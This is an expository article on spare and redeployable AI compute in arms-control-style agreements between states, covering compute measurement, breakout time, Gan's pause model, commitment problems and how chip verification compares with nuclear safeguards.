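# Spare and rapidly deployable compute in AI governance and verification

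## What spare compute is and how it is measured

Spare compute is computing capacity that a state or company has, or will soon have, and could use to train stronger artificial intelligence (AI) models or run more copies of existing ones. It matters mainly for agreements to limit AI development. Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model above a certain size, but both keep large fleets of chips for commercial work that the agreement allows, such as answering customers' questions and writing software. If either state could move those chips to a forbidden training run, how well the limit works depends on how soon the chips could start training something large and whether the other side would find out in time to respond.

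### Chips, training and inference

AI chips are processors that perform many simple calculations at once. Operators install them by the thousand in data centers, which supply electricity, cooling and a network between the chips. Gan (2026) counts chips, data centers and power as compute in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two countries. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly includes networking, power supplies and cooling in its definition of AI hardware.

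Training is computation that creates or changes a model. The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. In the first phase of training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares the model's prediction of each next word fragment (a token) with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions, without changing its parameters.

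In practice, training and inference overlap. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference, because the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored. Companies also use finished models to write synthetic training data for new ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how such methods make the phases of a model's lifecycle harder to separate. This complicates a limit on training, because some of the work it should cover looks much like serving customers.

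Both kinds of work also compete for the same hardware. In Gan's model, a lab divides its compute among customers (*i*), research that makes models more capable (*x*) and safety research (*s*), with *i* + *x* + *s* = 1. The illustrative lab, running at full speed, puts half of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety, which leaves 45% for customers. If an agreement forbids the capability research, the lab still has all its chips, but half of them have no assigned work from the first day.

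### Two units

Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to be one of the most capable if it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

Fleets mix chips from several makers and generations, so analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would have the same total peak speed. *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. An 8-bit number is a short, imprecise one that chips process quickly. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s equal about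 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

This measures theoretical speed and leaves out how much memory the chips have and how well the network connects them. The draft treaty accounts for memory by covering any set of chips whose computing capacity *or* memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, so a cluster of slow chips with enough memory is also covered.

### Four kinds of spare compute

Besides chips, a large training run needs steady power for weeks or months. It also usually needs much more interconnect, the network that links chips in a data center, than inference does. In a common arrangement, groups of training chips process different portions of the data and repeatedly exchange the parameter adjustments each group has calculated, whereas chips that answer customers send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*,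 think this difference is large enough to support a safeguard in which chips are grouped into small pods whose outside connections can carry text but are too slow for efficient joint training. A training run also needs software that splits the work across thousands of chips, and staff who can keep it going. Erben and colleagues note that with 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes.

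Spare compute falls into four kinds according to how much of this is still missing, and therefore how long the owner must wait.

Idle compute, meaning working chips that have no task or no power, is usually the quickest to use. A data center with enough chips for peak afternoon demand will have some idle at three in the morning. The consultancy BCG suggests that inference prices may therefore come to follow supply and demand, as wholesale electricity prices do when they rise on hot afternoons and fall overnight. A few free hours a night are of little use for a training run that lasts months, but they would be enough for generating training data. Chips that an agreement requires its parties to shut down are a more serious concern. Scher and Thiergart observe that a chip drawing no power cannot contribute to a violation, but this holds only while the chip stays off. If the chips trained large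 models before the shutdown, the interconnect and software may still be in place, and the owner would need little more than electricity and a team to resume training.

Redeployable compute is already in use for other work, such as the chips Meta uses to select posts and advertisements for its users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes the programs on those chips as large transformers, the same family of model that underlies chatbots. The chips already have power, but to redeploy them the owner has to give up the revenue or service they provide, load training software and perhaps rewire the network if it was built for inference. Redeployment also requires the authority to reassign the chips. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so the firm that uses a chip often cannot reassign it without the firm that owns it, though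 a government might be able to order both.

Working chips can be poorly suited to training, and a count in H100-equivalents does not capture this. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware reported that the site's mix of chip architectures had made it unsuitable for training xAI's own Grok models, and that Anthropic was using it for inference.

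Some chips have been delivered but are not yet running. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors in May 2025 that its hardware began earning income about three months after delivery. By the end of that year, according to Epoch AI, the delay had fallen to weeks. Sellers may also record a sale before the cloud company receives the chips, so Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 overstates how many were running. Delivered chips need racks, cooling, network cabling, testing and, above all, a building with enough electricity. The wait is short if the building is ready, but otherwise it lasts until power is available.

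The last kind of spare compute is chips that manufacturers have not yet made. In April 2026, Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of additional capacity, which will arrive over a number of years. Such chips must still be fabricated, delivered and installed. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Future chips are useless to a state that wants to train a model next month, but they matter a great deal over a long agreement, because a limit on training that doesn't cover chip production leaves states free to keep ordering and installing new chips.

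Undeclared compute means chips that a party has not reported even though an agreement requires it to. It can be any of the four kinds, and the chips may be running, switched off or still in crates.

### Overhang, breakout and the time to respond

An overhang is capability that existing compute could yield quickly but that nobody has developed. It can build up even when every party complies with an agreement. For example, if two states stop training for two years while factories keep delivering chips, each could then train in a few weeks what would once have taken months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites two sources that raise this concern. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid capability gains once the agreement ends, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists a compute overhang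 among the ways a pause can backfire.

A breakout is a party's move, secret or open, from complying with a limit to gaining the capability the limit was meant to prevent. Unlike an overhang, a breakout requires a decision to abandon the limit. It does not require idle chips, since a government could cut off its chatbot users and start a forbidden run on the same hardware a few days later.

Breakout time, a term from nuclear diplomacy, is how long the move takes from start to finish. It has no agreed value for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question how long an actor would need, from various starting points, to make its own AI chips, build a data center or reach a given level of capability. A state that already has working chips starts much further along.

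The response window is the part of the breakout time in which the other party can still act effectively. Gan gives a simple version. A leading country has paused, and a follower secretly resumes development. The follower needs *T* months to reach the leader's frozen level. The leader notices after *D* months and needs another *ℓ* months to restart its own program. If the pause has longer than that to run, the leader stays ahead only if

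*D* + *ℓ* < *T*

so the time available for noticing is *T* − *ℓ*, which is Gan's response window. If restarting takes as long as catching up, the window is zero and even instant detection comes too late. Sanctions or sabotage would have delays of their own, and the same subtraction would apply.

In the same model, an overhang shortens the response window. With Gan's inputs, which include compute that doubles every six months, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to about 8.6 months after a year in which both countries comply. It falls because the follower has more chips to cheat with, even though neither country has gained any capability. If the leader can restart at once, inspections that take ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. Gan chose these inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the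 direction of the change deserves more weight than the exact number of months.

### How much training a fleet can do

The size of a training run follows from the hardware by a multiplication, which both Erben and colleagues and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use:

**training FLOP = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time**

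The first factor is the number of chips used in the run, which may be far below the number the company owns. If the number in use changes during the run, the European Commission has developers calculate the compute for each period separately and add up the results.

Peak speed is the maximum FLOP per second on the manufacturer's data sheet, and it depends on the precision of the numbers used in the calculation. An H100 reaches about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, but Erben and colleagues reported in 2025 that 16-bit training was still the industry standard, at least publicly. A fleet training in the 16-bit format delivers roughly half the operations per second that the 8-bit figure implies.

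No fleet reaches its peak performance, and language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of it, because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Slow interconnect makes them wait longer. In the formula, this share therefore captures much of the difference between a good training cluster and a collection of equally fast chips. An estimate that assumes a normal share for hastily converted inference hardware may be too high.

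Time is the duration of the run, which was usually two to four months for the most advanced models when Erben and colleagues wrote. Using fewer chips makes the run longer. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours to train on H100s. At half of the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The same run would take about 15 days on a thousand chips and about five months on a hundred, if both sets of chips achieved the same share of peak.

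A second method estimates training compute from the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens, and needs no information about the hardware. For each token, processing takes about two operations per parameter and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even where some of the inputs were guesses. An inspector who has both sets of figures can use one to check the other, although developers guard the details of their models more closely than their chip counts.

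The total depends partly on which computing the definition includes. The Commission counts the inference that produces private synthetic data, even when the developer discards the output. For example, if a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission excludes exploratory research whose only benefit is what the staff learn from it. This exclusion covers a lot of computing. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final run as the last step of a long and expensive search that includes experiments at many scales and models the company never releases.

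Breakout time includes the length of the training run, which equals the FLOP required divided by the product of the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. It also includes the weeks a party needs to clear the chips of other work, connect them and work out what to train. A state that ran its experiments before signing an agreement, or runs them as permitted research, will have done much of that last step before the breakout begins.

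## Why redeployable compute could make restraint unstable

A state that signs a limit on AI training but keeps a large commercial fleet of chips could break the limit at short notice, and so could its rival. The argument that this makes restraint fragile has four premises:

- A state can quickly move compute from permitted work to a forbidden program.
- The program then gives that state a decisive lead.
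- The rival notices too late to respond.
- Both states know all this in advance.

Moving working chips to a new task should be far quicker than building a data center. If inspectors come once a year, even a move that takes ten weeks, rather than hours or days, could be quick enough to make restraint unstable.

The claim about a decisive lead is the most speculative. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of such a lead. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, perhaps because AI systems could find every missile submarine and mobile launcher. If a few months' lead brings only better commercial products, a state would gain little from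 a breakout and could easily lose more to sanctions.

Late detection is plausible because a breakout may use the same chips in the same buildings, with no new construction for a satellite to photograph. The last premise, common knowledge, gives even an honest state a reason to move first, because it has to consider that its rival could cheat and that the rival has the same worry about it. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the economist Thomas Schelling describes a similar trap in the mobilizations of 1914. Railroads and army reserves made mobilization hard and even dangerous to stop, and a country preparing for war took the same steps as a country starting one. Likewise, if a government moved chips into a training cluster purely as a precaution, it would look to its rival like the start of a breakout.

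### The commitment problem

Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Gan takes as a starting point, defines arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. Both sides can want the agreement and still be tempted to cheat on it. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how that temptation can make a bargain fail even when both sides prefer it to conflict and neither misjudges the other's strength or aims.

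Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each period. War destroys a fraction *d* of its value, and the winner takes the rest. The rising state would win a war today with probability *p*, and next period with probability *p* + Δ. Once it is stronger, the declining state will have to concede at least (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) per period to avoid a war. If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). When both care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now if

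Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

so the shift in power has to be worth more than the war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of the value, the condition holds once Δ exceeds 25 percentage points. Both states would be better off if the rising one could promise not to use its new strength. But, as Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know the promise would be worthless once that state is dominant.

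A first-strike advantage has the same effect. If attacking raises a state's chance of winning by *f*, and being the target lowers it by *f*, Powell finds that bargaining fails when 2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*. A state that keeps bargaining gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and so in effect gives up some of its power.

Redeployable compute could produce both problems. If a rival's fleet grows during a pause, waiting becomes more dangerous, as in the preventive case. If breaking out first gives a lead of several months, each side also has a reason to pre-empt. The theory doesn't require a war, and Powell finds the same logic in models of coups and of legislators who insulate a policy from their successors. Restarting a paused AI program is likewise a costly way for one side to secure its share of future benefits before that share shrinks.

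The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Powell reworks an earlier model by James Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the stronger state makes a series of demands and the weaker one concedes without fighting. War comes when a single concession, such as giving up a mountain pass, shifts the balance sharply. For compute, this suggests that rivals may be able to bargain over slow growth in each other's fleets. A breakout is harder to bargain over because the balance could change a great deal before the other side can respond.

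### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan puts a number on that chance to respond. In the model, a leading country and a follower both pause, with the follower six months behind. Capability *F* runs from 0, for a system that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, for a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's progress per month is

*φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^½

where *K* is the country's compute, *x* is the share of it that goes to capability research, and *φ*(*F*) is how productive research is with models of capability *F*. Productivity rises tenfold between 0 and 1, because better models help with the research.

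The exponent of one half is the research elasticity, and it means that four times the compute only doubles the pace of research. With compute doubling every six months, research capacity doubles every year. The exponent also limits how much redeployment can speed up research. If a lab that gives half its compute to capability research and 45% to customers moved all the custombers' compute to capability research, it would have 1.9 times as much research compute, but its research would go only about 1.4 times as fast.

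The follower's progress has two parts:

own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower progresses through its own research, which speeds up as its compute and models improve, and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leading country. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. It slows as the gap narrows because there is less left to learn, so the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. A follower six months behind therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

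If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader halts. A follower that gets most of its progress from the leader has a high *u* and takes much longer to catch up than its six-month lag would suggest.

While both countries comply, the follower's own research and diffusion together determine how fast the catch-up time shrinks. After a year, the follower's research capacity has doubled but diffusion is no faster, so the catch-up time falls to 8.61 months instead of halving. After two years it is 5.74 months. Gan points out that this differs from the power shifts Powell analyzes, because only the capacity for a breakout grows. A government watching its lead in capability would see no change.

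### When both countries would agree to a pause

A shorter catch-up time doesn't by itself end an agreement, because the two countries could pay for better inspections. Gan therefore adds a game in which each country chooses whether to pause or advance. In the illustrative version, a country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and in a contested outcome each side gets half the control. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2. These values give the following payoffs, with the leader's first:

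| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

For example, a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. Both countries prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but without monitoring each does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

Monitoring changes the choice because a country that catches its rival cheating in time can restart its own program. The cheater then gets the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let *m* be the rate at which inspectors would find a secret program, in findings per month, and *w* the response window in months. Deterrence requires

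*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

where 0.383 is the logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5. The 2.2 is what a cheater gains over the race if nobody catches it in time, and the 1.5 is what both countries gain over the race by complying. The shorter the window, the more intensive the inspections have to be.

The countries must also be willing to pay for them. Each unit of *m* costs each country 27 in the example, and neither will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. That gives an upper limit:

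*m* ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months (0.383 / 0.0556), which Gan calls the critical window. If the leader can restart without delay, the response window equals the follower's catch-up time, which falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
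|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but paying them would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it would get in an open race.

The date when the agreement breaks down depends most on the cost of monitoring. At half the cost, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. By then, less time remains in the planned 36-month pause than the follower would need to catch up, so the game no longer applies. At double the cost, no agreement is possible even on the first day. A slower restart also shortens the agreement, which lasts until month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart and month 10.9 if it needs two. These periods are short compared with the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

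Two countries can also make an agreement last longer by committing to the same safety research. Gan estimates that this would cut the catastrophe risk under a compliant 36-month pause by about a third. Cutting the game's 10% risk by that much raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is then less tempted to cheat and will pay more for inspections, so a window of 5.44 months is enough, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

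Restraint is much harder for closely matched rivals. If a follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind and relies entirely on its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the baseline cost no agreement is possible. At half that cost, the critical window falls to about 3.45 months, so the two countries could begin a pause, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

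If the two sides are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so the response window as defined so far is zero. How long the agreement can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a decisive lead is equivalent to 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, the agreement can't start.

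### Which assumptions carry the result

The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan states that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Whatever these inputs are, the catch-up time keeps falling as long as compute grows during the pause. Doubling the length of the full-speed race from 18 to 36 months moves the date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

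The key assumption is therefore compute growth, which is set outside the model. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement ends at month 10.9. If the agreement also stopped new chips from coming online, the catch-up time would stop shrinking, since the shrinkage comes from new chips. Existing chips would still determine the initial length of the response window.

The model's weakest assumption is that the follower wins as soon as it passes the leader's frozen level of capability. In Gan's simulation, the leader still reaches the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36 months. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody left to learn from, and its own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability. The result therefore applies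 only if a temporary lead is useful even when the follower doesn't reach the top first, for example because the follower could disable the leader's data centers before the leader overtakes it again.

The leader might cheat too, and its window is assumed to stay fixed at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. If a leader's breakout is decisive only when it covers the whole distance from 0 to 1, the agreement still ends at month 18.9.

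For the agreement to hold, the threat to restart must also be credible. The game assumes lower catastrophe risks than the scenario it draws on, where racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe and a compliant 36-month pause carries a 2.3% chance. Under the scenario's risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating on the first day would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. The rival would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. If development is much safer, with a 25% chance of catastrophe for a single country at full speed, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement ends at month 0.1.

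In this model, a country can also be deterred from cheating even when cheating would probably succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret program has a 68% chance of going undetected, and the potential cheater complies only because cheating is no better a bet. A government that believes its survival is at stake would probably want more assurance. To cut that chance to 10% over a 12-month window, inspectors would need about 0.19 findings per month. At the model's prices, this would cost each country roughly 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

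Redeployable compute is most dangerous between near-equals that can do the research themselves. The baseline follower is much weaker, with research equivalent to what the leader could do using 1.7% of the leader's compute, and most of its early progress comes from diffusion. Halving the diffusion rate lengthens its initial catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds only 1.3 months. Protecting research secrets therefore delays a weak follower more than slowing its chip supply does.

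### Rivals without an agreement

Even without an agreement, each side may hold back for fear of what the other would do. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on a data center. They think sabotage is easy enough that the major AI powers are already in this position. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clearly communicated escalation steps, data centers far from cities and more transparency about what happens inside them, because the prospect of a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act while they still can.

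Redeployable compute makes it harder to deter a superintelligence project by threatening to sabotage or attack it. A purpose-built site would be a recognizable target, but a country with a dozen large commercial data centers could start a dangerous run at any of them without building one. If saboteurs stopped the run, it might resume at another data center. A rival would have to choose between waiting for proof that may come too late and attacking facilities that may only be serving customers.

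*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) analyzes a similar choice in conventional military competition. When a state's decision to arm is perfectly transparent, the threat of preventive war deters it from arming, and peace prevails. If the state can arm undetected, it may be tempted to do so before its rivals can stop it. Knowing this, the rivals may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

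A visible commercial fleet falls somewhere between those cases, because a rival can see the chips but not their purpose. A state also has good peaceful reasons to own them, so its rival can't credibly threaten war over every new data center. A cautious military planner might therefore treat the whole fleet as available for a breakout. The other side would see the resulting preparations and could reason the same way.

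It's less clear that governments behave like this. During the Cold War, many analysts believed that the United States drove the arms race by habitually overestimating future Soviet forces and then adding a margin for the worst case. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, argues that this account doesn't match what happened. Worst-case planning about AI chips is a real possibility, but the nuclear precedent for it is disputed.

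*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit not to use a decisive AI advantage against its adversaries. The paper concludes that this commitment would be hard to make credible to adversaries who were very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it. If adversaries doubted either point, partial measures might keep them from becoming afraid enough to start a preventive conflict.

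But more information about a rival can also make conflict more likely. Powell notes that Britain grew more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related result in a model of two racing AI developers. Verification makes the race more stable early on, when neither developer is close to a deployable system. Near the end, a laggard that can see its rival is about to win may deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. The paper proposes sharing the prize so that coming second is no longer a total loss. Sharing would also weaken the argument from redeployable compute, since a developer would gain less from a breakout if its rival received a share anyway.

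### Could large reserves on both sides be stabilizing?

If both sides can redeploy their chips quickly, the one that breaks out first may gain only a short head start before the other follows. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, make this argument for agreements that rely on secure processors attached to AI chips. In one type of agreement, these processors only report what the chips have been doing. Any party can then abandon the agreement quickly, but the others can do so just as quickly once they find out.

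Aarne and Petrie think the alternative, a processor that blocks forbidden work, could be less stable, because a state that had secretly learned to defeat the locks could use all its processors for that work while its rivals were still trying to unlock theirs. On this view, it is useful if the other side can redeploy its compute too.

They support the argument with a simple model in which two blocs either keep an agreement or race. If each bloc values winning the race at about 1.5 times the existing balance of power, and moving first gives it at most a 75% chance of winning, then a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe can be enough to keep both in the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar figure if losing and catastrophe are both worth nothing. Without any risk of catastrophe, defecting is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, compared with 1 for staying, and a risk of about 11% removes that advantage.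 But if winning is worth twice the existing balance, the risk has to exceed 33%. A government that expected AI to bring total dominance could easily value winning that highly, so the conclusion is more sensitive to the stakes than the 10% figure suggests.

Aarne and Petrie also say their argument would fail if a brief burst of forbidden computing could produce a decisive advantage before anyone responded. Agreements that depend on reporting alone would then be unstable and dangerous. With nearly real-time verification, they think the burst would have to succeed within perhaps hours, which they found implausible in 2025.

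Early nuclear strategy can help identify which kinds of compute reserve are stabilizing. Schelling (1960) describes a form of arms control that accepts retaliatory forces but tries to reduce their need to strike quickly to survive and their ability to gain from a surprise attack. The size of the forces alone doesn't achieve this. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a Cold War essay published by RAND, warned that the nuclear balance was precarious and that deterrence would take sustained effort. Reserve compute creates a similar pressure to act quickly if it sits in a few large data centers that an opponent could disable at the start of a breakout, because its owner has to use it early or risk losing it. Compute spread over many sites would be safer from attack but harder to inspect.

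The closest older parallel is a world without nuclear weapons in which several states still know how to build them. Schelling argued that such states would race to rebuild their arsenals in a crisis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation disagrees, and thinks disarmed states would be less likely to rebuild for advantage and less alarmed if a rival did. Nobody has tested either view. AI chips would be a more immediate temptation than knowing how to build a bomb, because they would already be running.

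Whether reserves on both sides help depends largely on how fast each side can detect the other's breakout. Suppose the follower needs 12 months to catch up and the leader needs four to restart. The leader then has eight months to detect the follower's breakout. If larger reserves halve both times, the leader can restart in two months but has only four to detect the breakout. Continuous monitoring of the chips could meet that deadline, but annual inspections would be too infrequent.

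## Why others think chips can be verified, and how they compare with nuclear material

A breakout is less dangerous if rivals can see it coming, and chips may be easier to watch than any other input to AI. A hundred thousand AI chips have to come from one of very few factories, and they need a building, a cooling system and a large supply of electricity, whereas an engineer can send an algorithm abroad in seconds.

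The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes the general case that chips can be verified. The most capable AI needs enormous amounts of compute, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large data centers are hard to hide. Governments can withhold chips from a developer, which they can't do with an algorithm that is already public. Inspectors can measure chips by their speed, memory and connections. Because TSMC makes most of the best chips, an agreement would need the cooperation of relatively few companies. TSMC's production records could also give inspectors a total to compare with the fleets that states report.

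All of this helps inspectors establish how many chips exist and where they are. Finding out what the chips are computing is harder. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examine whether states could do it under deliberately unfavorable assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.
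- Algorithms improve quickly, so a given amount of compute yields much more capability.
- Armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover that secret work too.

Even so, they conclude that states could verify rules on data center computations after about five years of serious effort, though not today. Satellites and spies can show roughly how many chips and power plants a rival is building, but not reliably what the chips are doing, so the rival would have to cooperate. Because governments would still have to build the verification system, it would do little to reassure a state worried about a breakout next year.

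### What nuclear inspections have achieved

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asks whether limits on AI would be harder to verify than those in past nuclear arms control. Baker considers only training on large numbers of specialized chips, with on-chip mechanisms, such as a tamper-evident activity log, to help inspectors.

Nuclear treaties have used three main verification systems. States without nuclear weapons report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts. The United States and Russia counted each other's missiles by satellite and, under later treaties, through inspections. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for nuclear tests. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest version of any of these systems. This record is encouraging but limited, because those versions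 faced only a few known attempts at serious violations, and undiscovered violations wouldn't appear in it.

Earlier nuclear safeguards failed because IAEA inspectors concentrated on the sites that states declared. Iraq came close to building a bomb through a secret program in buildings next to some of those sites. After the program was discovered in 1991, many states agreed to give inspectors more authority to look for undeclared facilities. AI verification could fail in the same way if inspectors counted every reported chip correctly but missed a large number that nobody had reported.

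Baker then compares the likely objections to AI inspections with objections that nuclear negotiators overcame. Companies and governments may not want to reveal where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly calculates that inspecting data centers might cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less, provided that the rules cover only very large-scale development and ordinary consumer chips offer no loophole. The calculation dates from 2023, before manufacturers had made most of today's AI chips.

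Governments also accepted intrusive inspections gradually. IAEA inspections began with research reactors, spread to all declared nuclear facilities in the 1960s and turned to undeclared ones in the 1990s. Unannounced visits, once considered an unthinkable breach of sovereignty, became an important part of the system. Baker recommends the same gradual approach for AI, starting with a limited system that inspectors can easily expand and developing ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. But nuclear inspections took three decades to expand this far, and in Gan's baseline scenario for AI, affordable inspections stop being enough after 19 months.

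### Chips, uranium and missiles compared

| Property | Fissile material | Warheads and missiles | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Many uranium sources and processing plants | A few governments | One company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips |
| Civilian use | Reactor fuel | Almost none | Most of their current work |
| Growth | A treaty can hold a stockpile steady for years | Roughly steady under a treaty | Rapid, with new generations of faster chips |
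| Detectable signature | Radiation and particles from enrichment | Silos are visible from space; mobile launchers are harder to follow | Buildings and power use are visible; the purpose of a computation is not |
| Speed of conversion | Days to a year to enrich, then time to build a weapon | Days to years to load reserve warheads | Potentially fast, with no change to the chip itself |
| Limit as one number | Kilograms at a given enrichment level | Deployed warheads | FLOP, but the capability per FLOP changes |

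The analogy between chips and nuclear material works best for counting. A state can report its chips the way it reports its uranium, and inspectors can check the report against what they find. This is easier for chips than for uranium, at least when the chips are new, because chip manufacturing is concentrated.

The comparison with nuclear material fails because a correct count of chips would not rule out a breakout. If a state takes uranium from a declared plant for a bomb, inspectors should find a shortfall in their accounts. If it enriches the uranium on site, they can measure the change. But a breakout can use chips where they already are, so inspectors could find every chip in place and still miss it. They would have to check how the chips are being used, and Baker finds no obvious nuclear precedent for that. There is also no equivalent of the distinctive particles that centrifuges release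 when they make weapons-grade uranium.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect arms control. Missiles in silos are easy to tell apart from civilian equipment, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI between these two cases. A training cluster is a large industrial installation with a visible power supply, but the same cluster can run commercial products, permitted research and secret military work.

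Aircraft between the two world wars may be a closer parallel to chips than anything nuclear. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe how the great powers managed to limit battleships but not air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them without formal inspections. Civilian aircraft could become bombers in wartime, and their factories could switch to military production. The United States ruled out limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify the line between civilian and military industry. A data center under construction resembles a battleship, since outsiders can see it and have time to react, but a running one is more like an aircraft because it can be switched to a prohibited use.

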